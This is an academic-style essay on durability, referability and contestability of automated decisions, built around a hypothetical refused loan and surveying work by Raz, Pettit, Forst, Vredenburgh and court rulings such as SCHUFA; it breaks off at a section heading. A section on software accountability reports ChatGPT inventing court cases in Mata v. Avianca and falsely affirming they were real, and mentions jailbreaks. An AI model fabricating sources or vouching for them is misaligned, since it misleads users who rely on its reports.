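# Contestability and referability of automated decisions

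## What durable, referable and contestable mean

An automated decision is one that an organisation makes about a person wholly or partly by computer. Examples include a bank refusing a loan because of a scoring model, or an agent built on a language model turning down a refund request. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a decision as automated even when a human takes it, provided the human relies on the software's output. Contestability is the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it when they think it is wrong. A challenge needs a fixed target, so the decision must be durable, meaning that it lasts in the form it had when it was made. It must also be referable, meaning that outsiders can find it and the reasons for it.

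### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender refuses credit whenever a statistical model puts an applicant's probability of default, the chance of failing to repay, above 0.20. For one applicant, the model's estimate is 0.23, calculated using the monthly income of €1,900 recorded in the lender's files. The applicant actually earns €2,400.

The decision here is the refusal, not the number, 0.23, that led to it. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the lender decides about.

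The 0.20 threshold is a normative constraint, meaning a standard that makes a decision right or wrong regardless of what the decider prefers. The lender wrote the threshold and can change it tomorrow, but an employee who refuses someone at 0.15 today has still made a mistake. Lenders also work under constraints they did not write. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski (2026) discusses in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, requires them to assess creditworthiness on "relevant and accurate information" about income and expenses. The refusal satisfies the threshold rule, since 0.23 is more than 0.20, but it is still defective because it does not meet the accuracy requirement.

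The lender's computers keep a log, a time-ordered list of events in the running system, such as a new application at 10:02:11, a read of the income field, a call to the model, a return value of 0.23, and a change of status to "declined". A decision record, by contrast, covers one decision and sets out what the lender decided, who decided it, on what facts, under which rule, with what limits, and how to challenge the result. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step in between, where somebody applied a rule to the material. The log above omits this step, since it contains the value 0.23 and the status "declined" but not the 0.20 threshold.

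An explanation describes how the decision came about. For example, the model took in an income of €1,900, among other things, and returned 0.23. A justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable under the applicable rules. In this case, the lender refuses applicants above 0.20, and this applicant's estimate, on the facts of the case, is 0.23, so the lender refuses. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that a justification aims to show why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it. Górski gives the example of judges, whom people expect to provide the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, but not the neuron firing patterns behind a ruling.

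The payslip shows how far apart the two can come. Once the applicant produces it, the explanation stands untouched, because the model really did use €1,900 and really did return 0.23. The justification collapses, because it needed the €1,900 to be true. (Usage varies. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, keep "justification" for the defence of using a model at all, across everyone it scores, and treat single decisions separately.)

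### Durable

A decision is durable if its identity, content and grounds stay the same after it is made, so that a reader next week and a judge in three years are considering the same decision. A durable decision can still be reversed. A lender can withdraw a loan refusal, for example, provided the original refusal and its grounds stay on file.

Suppose the lender's refusals always come with traceable reasons and a working appeal, but do not last. Every night the software rescores open applications with the newest model and overwrites the reasons in the customer file. On Monday the file shows a score of 0.23 and an income of €1,900, and the applicant posts the payslips. On Friday the appeals officer opens the file and finds a score of 0.22, from a newer model that leaves out income and relies on credit history. The file has shown proper reasons throughout and the officer has full power to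 reverse the refusal, but the payslips answer a reason the lender no longer gives. American courts address the same problem by reviewing a government agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked at the time. As Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court said one purpose of this rule is to spare litigants from chasing a moving target.

Durability can also fail when nobody rewrites the record. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes labels, which are kept up by convention, from references computed from the content, which change whenever it does. In the software operation that prompted Azarang's study, the release label in one file had been wrong for twelve consecutive releases, while every content-based reference in the same file was correct. If the lender writes "scored with the current credit model" on the refusal, the words will survive for decades but will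 refer to a different model each year.

### Referable

A decision is referable if people other than the decider can cite it and can trace it to the rule, the facts, and how the decider applied the rule to them. The definition combines two senses of "refer", since others can refer to the decision and the decision refers to its reasons.

An applicant may think a refusal unlawful, the lender may think it routine, and a regulator may have no view yet, but all three need to be able to refer to the same refusal. *Neutral Substrates* (Case, 2026) divides stable reference into individuation (what counts as one decision), co-reference (whether two documents concern the same decision) and persistence (whether it is still the same decision later, which is where referability depends on durability). Case warns that a reference number doesn't guarantee any of these; somebody has to establish that "4471"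 on the letter and row 4471 in the database are the same refusal. Case also proposes that hostile parties can share a record by writing down who asserted a disputed claim, without endorsing the claim itself. For example, they could record "The lender's file gives the income as €1,900", which is true even if the figure is wrong, instead of "Income: €1,900".

In the other sense, a reader can trace refusal 4471 to the threshold in force that day, the income entry, the estimate and the comparison between 0.23 and 0.20. Either sense can hold without the other. Anyone can cite the refusal from a letter that reads "Ref. 4471: declined", but the letter doesn't give the reason. An internal memo may explain the policy and its usual grounds well without identifying any refusal that rests on them. Brandes similarly separates the fields in a decision record that let a reader cite it from those that let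 a reader use it.

Suppose the lender keeps file 4471 unaltered forever and an appeals officer can reverse any refusal on stated grounds, but nothing links the refusal to the €1,900 income figure in the file. The applicant can write "I can afford this loan", and the officer can agree or disagree. Neither questions the income figure, because neither knows that the scoring system used it. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), one can challenge a reason by questioning its validity or by pointing to another reason that overrides it. Both require knowing the reason. The requirements are therefore not fully independent, since without the link the applicant still has a formal right of appeal, but a weak one.

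"Referability" is not an established term of art. Its neighbours are, and each covers part of the ground:

- Answerability is the obligation to respond to somebody's questions about one's conduct. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, make it the core of accountability. It belongs to the decider, though, and a decider can be answerable for a decision that nobody can any longer reconstruct.
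- Traceability comes from engineering. The software standard that Azarang quotes defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items, such as a requirement and the component that meets it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) asks for more, including how a system came to exist and for what purpose. A complete trace can still lead to a bad reason.
- Reviewability, in the sense of Cobbe and colleagues, means keeping suitable records through the whole life of a system, from its commissioning to later investigations, so that a reviewer can assess it. It takes in individual decisions but ranges much wider.
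- The duty to give reasons is a legal obligation, and a patchy one. EU law imposes it in general terms under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, has no general duty of the kind.

### Contestable

A decision is contestable if the decision subject can challenge it on stated grounds before someone able to change it.

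Writers disagree about what contestability includes. For Huang and Grote, the decision subject must receive enough information to ground a demand that the decider revoke the decision. They treat the existence of a body to hear that demand as a background condition. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) includes the channel for a challenge in contestability itself, and sets out a sequence that Lyons and colleagues proposed: the decision, notice of it, notice that one may contest it, an explanation, a means of lodging the challenge, and a review. Alfrink and colleagues go furthest and call an AI system contestable when it is open to human intervention throughout its life, including during design. This broad definition suits campaigners and regulators better than a refused loan applicant, who had no say in the lender's choice of training data and wants the refusal changed.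 The applicant needs both information and a channel for the challenge.

Contesting a decision also differs from recourse, which is advice on what a person can change to get a different decision next time. Recourse presupposes that the present decision is correct. Huang and Grote describe it as cooperative and forward-looking, whereas a challenge is adversarial and concerns a decision already made. "Increase your income and apply again" is reasonable recourse for someone who earns €1,900. The applicant in the example already has the higher income, so this advice wrongly attributes the lender's mistake to the applicant.

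A decision can be durable and referable without being contestable. In that case, the letter still gives the number 4471, the income of €1,900, the estimate of 0.23 and the threshold of 0.20, and none of these ever change. The applicant spots the error in seconds and telephones. The person who answers sees the same file and agrees that the income is wrong, but has no authority to change the refusal. Nobody is responsible for running the model again, so nobody finds out whether an income of €2,400 would have brought the estimate under 0.20.

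### Accountability as a relation

The usual definition of accountability comes from public administration research, and Brandes, Cobbe and colleagues, and Novelli and colleagues all build on it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens chose this narrow sense deliberately. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not, which is the kind the loan case needs.

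The lender first has to explain and justify the refusal, and it does so after the decision is made. The refusal must therefore remain unchanged, which is durability, and the lender must be able to trace it to its reasons, which is the second sense of referability. A lender that can no longer trace the reasons can still give a plausible explanation, and the forum will have trouble distinguishing it from the true one.

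Questioning also needs the first sense, because an ombudsman who asks about refusal 4471 must get an answer about that refusal. It needs durability too, because otherwise the answers to two successive questions may concern different grounds. To judge the decision, the forum needs a normative constraint to measure it against. If the forum knows only the 0.20 threshold, it will find nothing wrong, because it can catch the error only by applying the accuracy requirement to the €1,900.

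Contestability concerns the consequences an actor can face. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He also holds that transparency alone is not accountability, because it need not bring scrutiny by a specific forum. A lender could publish its entire model without any particular body ever examining what it did. Among the possible consequences, he includes a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions. The applicant needs someone to have that power, and it matters who. Novelli and colleagues remark that being accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all, and this concern applies to a lender whose only appeals officer reports to the head of lending.

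Bovens's definition gives the decision subject no role. A regulator that inspects a hundred of the lender's files a year, asks hard questions and fines the lender for the bad ones would satisfy every element of it. But the regulator may never inspect the applicant's file, and if it does, the lender can pay the fine and leave the refusal in place. Contestability also requires that the person affected can start the process and that the result can affect the decision as well as the decider. Neither requirement follows from the definition, so both need an argument about what deciders owe to the people they decide about.

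## Why accountability calls for reasons and a right to object

### Closing deliberation and giving reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), held that someone who decides does more than form an intention. The person also stops weighing the considerations on either side and treats the decision as a reason not to start again. Raz called such reasons exclusionary, because they take other reasons out of consideration instead of outweighing them. On this view, a lender that refuses a loan and then reconsiders it with an open mind every night has not yet decided anything. An argument for durability can start from here:

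1. To decide is to close deliberation on a result.
2. Other people can rely on a decision, or object to it, only if they can tell that deliberation has closed and what the result was.
3. So a decision about other people has to keep a result that they can identify.

Raz was writing about how one person reasons, so the step about other people goes beyond his account. That step is plausible for a loan refusal, because an applicant who cannot tell whether the lender has finished deciding has no decision to appeal.

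For Raz, a decision is a reason to stop deliberating, but the lender can still consider the applicant's payslips. A decision excludes only some reasons, and people usually decide on the understanding that they will look again if important new information turns up. Reopening a refusal on a whim would disregard the decision, but a loan officer can reopen it because the applicant's true income is €2,400. The decision also excludes reasons only for whoever made it, so an ombudsman has no reason of this kind to leave the refusal alone.

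None of this supports keeping the grounds of a decision. People often remember what they decided and forget why, and the decision works just as well. The case for keeping the grounds comes from another legal theorist, Frederick Schauer, whose article *Giving Reasons* (1995) concerns what happens when a decider states them:

1. A reason is more general than the decision it supports.
2. Someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, though not an absolute one, to follow it in the other cases it covers.
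3. So a decider who gives a reason in one case takes on a commitment about others.

When a lender gives a reason for refusing an applicant, it commits itself to applying that reason to other applicants too. If it refuses someone because their estimated probability of default is above 0.20, the same reason covers everyone above 0.20. If the lender then approves someone at 0.24, the refused applicant can ask why. The lender may have a good explanation, but it has to give one. A lender that overwrites its recorded reasons every night escapes this commitment, because nobody can show what it wrote last month.

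Schauer saw the commitment as having a drawback as well as a benefit, because the decider knows the case at hand and has to guess at the others. This helps explain why juries give verdicts without reasons and why the US Supreme Court turns down most petitions without comment. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, a later article that Sherwin (2006) discusses, Schauer argued that judges who make a rule while looking at one dispute tend to mistake that dispute for a typical one. A lender that sets a single threshold for all applicants in advance largely avoids this problem, but a refund agent built on a language model doesn't. It may tell one customer that the shop never refunds opened goods, and the next customer may have opened a box and found a broken kettle. Whether the agent's statement commits the shop depends on whether the shop takes responsibility for what its agent writes.

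A lender could accept everything Raz and Schauer say about deciding and giving reasons and still withhold its reasons from an applicant. Showing that it must disclose them requires an argument about what it owes the applicant.

### Domination and justification

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers one, built on a view of freedom. According to Pettit, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at will. Pettit calls this condition domination. For organisations that decide about people, the argument runs:

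1. Whoever can interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices dominates that person, even without interfering.
2. A power to interfere is arbitrary unless the people under it can effectively contest its use.
3. Organisations that decide about visas, benefits or credit have a power to interfere in people's choices.
4. So these organisations dominate anyone who cannot effectively contest their decisions.

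Pettit adds that people can contest decisions effectively only if the decisions rest on considerations they can dispute, and if they have a channel for the dispute and a forum to hear it. An appeals officer with full powers therefore does not end the domination if the applicant is given no reasons they can dispute.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk describes a case in which the people affected had very little they could contest. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups and revoking visas on that basis. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration statute, later mentioned only a criminal-records check, and showed the students no evidence. By Pettit's argument, the programme would be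 wrong even if every revocation was correct, because the students depended on the department happening to be right.

Pamuk finds a subtler form of the problem in recourse. A child-protection agency might use a risk model to tell parents what to change to get their child back, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. If the advice is correct, it gives the parents a way to regain custody that they didn't have before. But the agency also gains power over how they live, and unless the parents know why those changes matter, they cannot tell whether the advice serves their interests.

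The premise most open to doubt is that all these organisations interfere in people's choices. A state plainly interferes when it revokes a visa, but a lender that refuses a loan only declines to make an offer, and the applicant can try elsewhere. How much that helps the applicant depends on the market. If ten lenders buy their income data from the same agency, all ten will receive the figure of €1,900. The argument from domination is therefore strongest against governments and against firms that people cannot realistically avoid.

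Rainer Forst derives a right to object from respect for persons. The argument of *The Right to Justification* (2012) is roughly this:

1. Whoever subjects other people to a norm claims that it is valid for them too.
2. The claim holds only if those people could not reject the norm on reciprocal and general grounds.
3. So people subject to a norm have a right to a justification that meets this test.

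Reciprocity means that decision-makers may not claim for themselves what they refuse to others, or assume that others share their values. Generality means that they may not leave out the objections of anyone affected. A lender that treats its own file as proof of income but refuses to look at payslips violates reciprocity, because it demands trust in its own evidence but denies that trust to the applicant's. For Forst, even a lender that never made a mistake would wrong its applicants by acting as if it owed them no reasons.

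Forst's test applies to norms, however, and the applicant in the loan case does not object to the norm. A threshold of 0.20 might easily pass the test even if the lender applied it to the wrong income. To cover the refusal itself, the argument needs a further premise, that a norm's justification extends to a decision only if the decider applied the norm correctly. That premise is hard to deny, and it gives the applicant a claim to see both the norm and how the lender applied it.

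### Whose standards count

A decider may give reasons that the decision subject rejects. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that defends its credit scores by the past success of its machine-learning techniques, by the scientific rigour of its psychometric test or, fancifully, by divine providence. A customer may be sceptical of all of these. If the bank's standards prevail, Binns argues, accountability becomes a rubber stamp. If the customer's standards prevail, a single sceptic can defeat even the most accurate and ethical system. Binns looks for a way out in public reason, the idea in political philosophy that rules for everyone need a justification from a common point of view:

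1. Automated systems embody assumptions about knowledge and morality on which reasonable people disagree.
2. Power over people who disagree is legitimate only if its holder can justify it by principles that all reasonable people can accept.
3. So deciders must be able to account for their systems' outputs by such principles, and neither side may insist on standards of its own.

Public reason rules out justifications based on divine providence, and on some versions it admits widely accepted science. It settles less about actual credit scoring. Binns notes that online lenders have looked at how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. Even if both correlate with repayment, reasonable people can disagree about whether it is fair to judge an applicant by how other fast scrollers have behaved, and both sides can appeal to equality of opportunity.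 Binns expects the common principles to emerge from reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. This gives people a way to conduct the argument, but it may take a long time to produce an answer. Some philosophers also apply public reason only to the state, which would exclude private banks.

Lechterman (2021) argues in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that accountability cannot fill the gap by itself. A credit-rating system may have well-meaning designers, widen access to credit, reduce defaults, and still treat certain people unfairly. Whether to condemn it depends on how much weight intentions, actions and results deserve, and no procedure for demanding answers can settle that. Lechterman concludes that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with standards people have already agreed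 on. An ombudsman can establish that the lender used the wrong income, but cannot tell from the lender's duty to answer whether a threshold of 0.20 is too strict. Having more standards to choose from doesn't necessarily help, since deciders can, as Lechterman points out, pick whichever burdens them least.

Lechterman thinks accountability is still useful when people disagree about ethics, because demanding an account can expose gross wrongdoing, and the accounts that deciders give can help regulators develop better standards. The false income figure is an easy case because using it is wrong under any theory of fair lending. An applicant who objects to the threshold, or to the use of scrolling speed, would have a harder case to make.

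People also disagree about who may demand an account. Lechterman takes from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron a distinction between agent accountability, which someone owes to whoever delegated a task to them, and forensic accountability, which concerns responsibility for wrongs, including wrongs to outsiders. According to research Lechterman cites, the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A lender can likewise satisfy its shareholders without giving the applicant any account of its decision. Pettit and Forst both argue from what a decider owes the people under its power, so by their arguments satisfying shareholders is not enough.

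### Explanation as a means of self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from what people need to deal with institutions. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a teacher-evaluation model whose scores were used in decisions to dismiss teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh argues that opacity of this sort threatens people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them under the decision-makers' rules. Self-advocacy covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to satisfy them, and getting mistakes corrected.

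1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and comes at a tolerable cost.
2. Informed self-advocacy is a weighty interest wherever an institution has authority over people who cannot avoid it.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
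4. Deciders can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanation from such institutions.

Vredenburgh considers an apparent counterexample to the claim that explanations work better than other information. Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He never received an explanation, yet his father filed a discrimination complaint based on that score alone. But the father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that applicants without such a father would have complained. Someone who learns only their score does not know why an employer thinks it relevant, and so has trouble seeing that it may be a bad reason to reject them.

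The cost of explanations is harder to deal with. Tailoring them to each person may be too expensive, and simpler ones may be too crude to use. Vredenburgh settles for high-level descriptions of the rules and free expert help in using them. Caseworkers in Indiana's welfare system gave this kind of help before the state automated its eligibility process. A claimant denied for "failure to cooperate" could phone one and find out which signature was missing.

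A description of a rule can help people contest decisions made with it, as an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows. The system spread each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could contest mistaken debts without detailed information about their own notice.

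The same remedy would help the refused loan applicant less, because the Australian error was in the rule and the lender's is in a single entry. Vredenburgh partly allows for this, asking for more personal explanations where more is at stake and noting that US law already requires creditors to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Even so, the argument relies on explaining rules to limit the burden of explanation, so it supports making policies referable more strongly than making each decision referable.

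Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base people's right to an explanation from businesses on trust. Companies use people's data in ways that nobody could foresee when those people consented. Their consent is therefore incomplete when they give it, and a company that relies on their trust owes them an explanation later.

### The case against a right to explanation

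Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees with Vredenburgh that a right needs a case strong enough to justify its burdens, but doubts that this one has it:

1. Explanations of automated decisions matter because they let people check for fairness, control their own affairs and detect harm to society.
2. For these purposes people often need to know why a factor counted, as well as which factor did.
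3. Complex systems may not reveal the factors reliably, and it is doubtful that they have reasons at all.
4. Meeting the demand would also expose institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced.
5. So the case for a right is in serious trouble, and people would do better to judge automated decisions by their outcomes.

A lender might refuse a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. It might count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. The difference matters for fairness, but the applicant cannot tell which reason applies just from knowing that loan history was a factor. Taylor thinks asking the model why is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, regardless of how the system works internally.

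A focus on outcomes helps detect discrimination, which seldom shows in a single decision. Vredenburgh also relies on statistics to detect it. US regulators treat a hiring procedure as suspect when it selects members of a protected group at less than about 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group, and the employer then has to justify the procedure. But results across a population can hide individual mistakes. Suppose the lender refuses every group at the same rate and forecasts defaults accurately, but one file in a hundred contains a wrong income. The lender would pass an audit of outcomes, and the applicant who earns €2,400 would still have no loan. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well attention to outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

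The comparison with the cloud also fits the model better than it fits the lender. The lender knows why it set the threshold at 0.20, even if nobody knows exactly how the model arrived at 0.23. Taylor grants that an automated system may have reasons by proxy, those of the company using it, but objects that companies often hide them. Companies choose to hide their reasons, however, and a right to explanation would forbid them from doing so.

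Defenders of explanation have also argued that good outcomes are not enough. Seth Lazar, whose position Taylor summarises, holds that power is subject to a publicity requirement, meaning that the people who authorise its use should be able to determine that its holder is using it legitimately and with proper authority. Outcomes cannot establish this, because a benefits agency might correctly identify everyone who should lose benefits but do so using medical files it had no right to open. Grant, Behrends and Basl, whose 2025 article Pamuk cites, argue that deciders owe decision subjects due consideration. A lender that refused all the right applicants for irrelevant reasons would fail in that duty even though its decisions were correct.

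Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a right to an explanation in most cases. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to an account of a whole decision system. They find each one superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or inferior to another way of securing what matters. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

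The loan case gives some support to the objection that explanations are unnecessary. A right to inspect and correct one's file would also let the applicant find the wrong income, without any explanation of the refusal. This would work well for a short file. But if the file had four hundred entries, the applicant would have to check them all, and would not know whether a mistake they found had affected the result.

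The argument from rarity is less convincing. An interest can be important enough to justify protecting everyone, even if few people ever need the protection. Courts try every defendant who pleads not guilty without first asking how often trials save the innocent. The rare cases are also hard to pick out in advance, because often nobody can tell that a refusal is unjustified until someone has explained it. Karlan and Kugelberg have a stronger case if explaining every decision costs so much that the money would prevent more injustice elsewhere, which will depend on the kind of decision.

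### The double-standard charge

Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar choices in science policy. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, had made a related complaint about the comparison with human deciders, worrying that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument before rejecting it:

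1. Human deciders are no more transparent than opaque AI systems.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

The claim about human deciders is quite plausible. A loan officer who dislikes a nervous applicant may sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason for a refusal, and neither of them will ever learn the real one. Zerilli and colleagues' recommendation is also more moderate than the argument implies. They want automated decisions to be justified as people justify human action, by considerations for and against, and they see little use in descriptions of a system's internal architecture. This weakens the case for demanding the inner workings of a neural network, but people can still ask for the rule, the facts and how the rule was applied to the facts, as they do with human officials.

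The argument that human opacity means there is nothing to worry about is much weaker, because one could equally conclude that human deciders should be more transparent too. Vredenburgh's right applies to any bureaucracy, and her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom human officials arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Hill objects that AI systems are opaque in a different way from people. People have learned from long experience how a tired or prejudiced official goes wrong, but they have no comparable feel for how a scoring model does.

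In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans in two kinds of situation. Scale is another reason for the higher standard, because a faulty model affects everyone who applies for a loan, not just the people who see one prejudiced loan officer. It is also easier to make software record its inputs and the rule it applied than to make an official remember them.

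### Whether software can answer for its decisions

The arguments so far assume that an organisation makes the decision, but as software agents take on more decisions, some writers ask whether the software itself could be accountable. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems built on optimisation cannot be, whatever their scale. The argument mainly concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and training adjusts the original model to earn higher scores.

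1. A system responds to norms only if it treats some boundaries as absolute and stops when it is about to cross one.
2. An optimising system puts every value on a single scale and always takes the option that scores highest.
3. So an optimising system will trade away any boundary for a large enough gain, and it never stops because going on would be wrong.
4. So it cannot respond to norms, and the people who use it must bear all the accountability.

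Sarma explains that if factual accuracy earns 100 points, such a system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma sees this pattern in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it had said they were. In Sarma's view, the system was working as designed, and the mistake was to treat its output as testimony.

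Optimisation describes a model's training better than its use. When a trained model answers a customer, it generates text from a network shaped by training, rather than scoring every possible reply and choosing the highest. The mathematics of training does not rule out that such a network contains a boundary it never trades off against anything else. Sarma replies that anything training produces is a weighted preference, and points to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks show that some boundaries give way, but not that all of them must.

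Accountability also does not usually require absolute boundaries. Courts hold companies to account even though many companies treat a fine as just another cost. And Sarma accepts that no outside observer can conclusively establish that any system, even a human being, has the required mechanism, so a forum could not use its presence to decide who must be held to account.

A warning in the same paper holds despite these objections. Organisations often appoint people to check automated outputs and then give them tight quotas. Sarma argues that under this pressure, reviewers start checking whether an output has the expected form, and nobody judges whether it is right. An appeals officer with three minutes per file is under the same pressure.

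In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what a software agent would need to account for its actions and to demand the same of others. Before acting, it would choose plans knowing that it might have to answer for them. While acting, it would decide what information to keep. Afterwards, it would report what it did, answer follow-up questions, and accept a judgment and a remedy.

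In one fictional example, a delivery robot in an earthquake relief operation gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, meets an unmapped hazard and arrives hours late, while the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot answers that its rule allows such requests only for missions with a priority above 5 and only when the latest map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour for all robots, orders more frequent mapping, and sends a large drone with the supplies.

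The robot's answer is useful because it is general in the way Schauer described. The robot cites a rule and a fact, so the operator can see that the rule is at fault and correct it for this case and every later one. The answer also makes the operator accountable. The operator postpones maintenance to allow more mapping, and when drones start to fail a few days later, a supervisor traces the failures to that order. The robot must report the rule it actually followed, though it need not treat a boundary as absolute. Accurate reporting is easier to ensure for an explicit rule about maps than for a language model that composes its reasons in prose.

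However, the robots in this story answer to the operator, and the wounded never get to question anyone. The wounded receive supplies because the operator noticed the delay. Sanctions can also fail to help the person affected. Lechterman reports the philosophers Floridi and Sanders's proposal that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting a scoring model would do nothing for the applicant who earns €2,400. Software could explain the refusal to that applicant, and could even argue about it, but the lender has the money and the authority to lend it.

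## When an output becomes a decision and its grounds are fixed

### From score to effect

A loan refusal happens in several steps. The model returns a score of 0.23, and software compares it with the cutoff of 0.20 and sets the application's status to "declined". The lender adopts that result when an employee approves it, or automatically under a standing policy of acting on the status the software sets. The lender then notifies the applicant.

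A lender first commits itself when it adopts a model's output, so adoption is the natural place to locate the decision. Before then, the applicant has nothing to contest. A score may never affect anyone, since lenders also score old files to test new models, and a "declined" status isn't a decision if an employee can still override it. But the applicant cannot see the adoption and can only react to the notice. The effect may even come before the notice, as when a benefits agency's software stops a payment on Monday and prints the letter on Thursday.

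Which step counts as making the decision can determine the outcome of a case, as in a refugee dispute that the Federal Court of Australia recounted in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). On 12 June 1998 a tribunal member signed a decision and handed it to the registry. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent further submissions. Registry staff sealed the copies on 16 June and notified the applicant by a letter dated 18 June. The trial judge, Finn, held that the decision already existed when the member handed it over, so the submissions came too late. On Finn's account, making a decision involves reaching a conclusion by a mental process and then making it final through an outward act. The appeal judges accepted this account but disagreed about how it applied to the facts.

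Finn's account suits a person who signs a document. It is less clear how to treat an output that nobody thought about, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions.

### The credit score in SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which predict how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged the rejection in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the EU's highest court to interpret Article 22 of the General Data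 Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure", and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the processing by SCHUFA, the credit agency, was automated. On the score's effect on OQ, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

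The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA. She might be entitled to demand it from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have it. This is a good reason for the ruling, which places a decision with the company that holds the grounds.

The drawback is that the score's status depends on how someone else uses it. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a certain score, while another gives the score to a loan officer who weighs it among many other factors. SCHUFA has then made a decision about the first bank's applicant but not about the second's, although it did the same calculation for both. The Court also didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but refusal in 70 per cent of cases might not be.

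In the running example the lender uses its own model, so the refusal is still the decision to challenge. If an outside agency had supplied the 0.23, there could be two decisions, and the applicant would take the payslips to the agency and any objection to the threshold to the lender. Ride-hailing drivers can be in a similar position. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that both the calculation of drivers' "fraud probability scores" and the deactivation of their accounts were automated decisions. Such a decision gives the person further rights under the GDPR, including in many cases a right to contest it.

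### The tax letter in Pintarich

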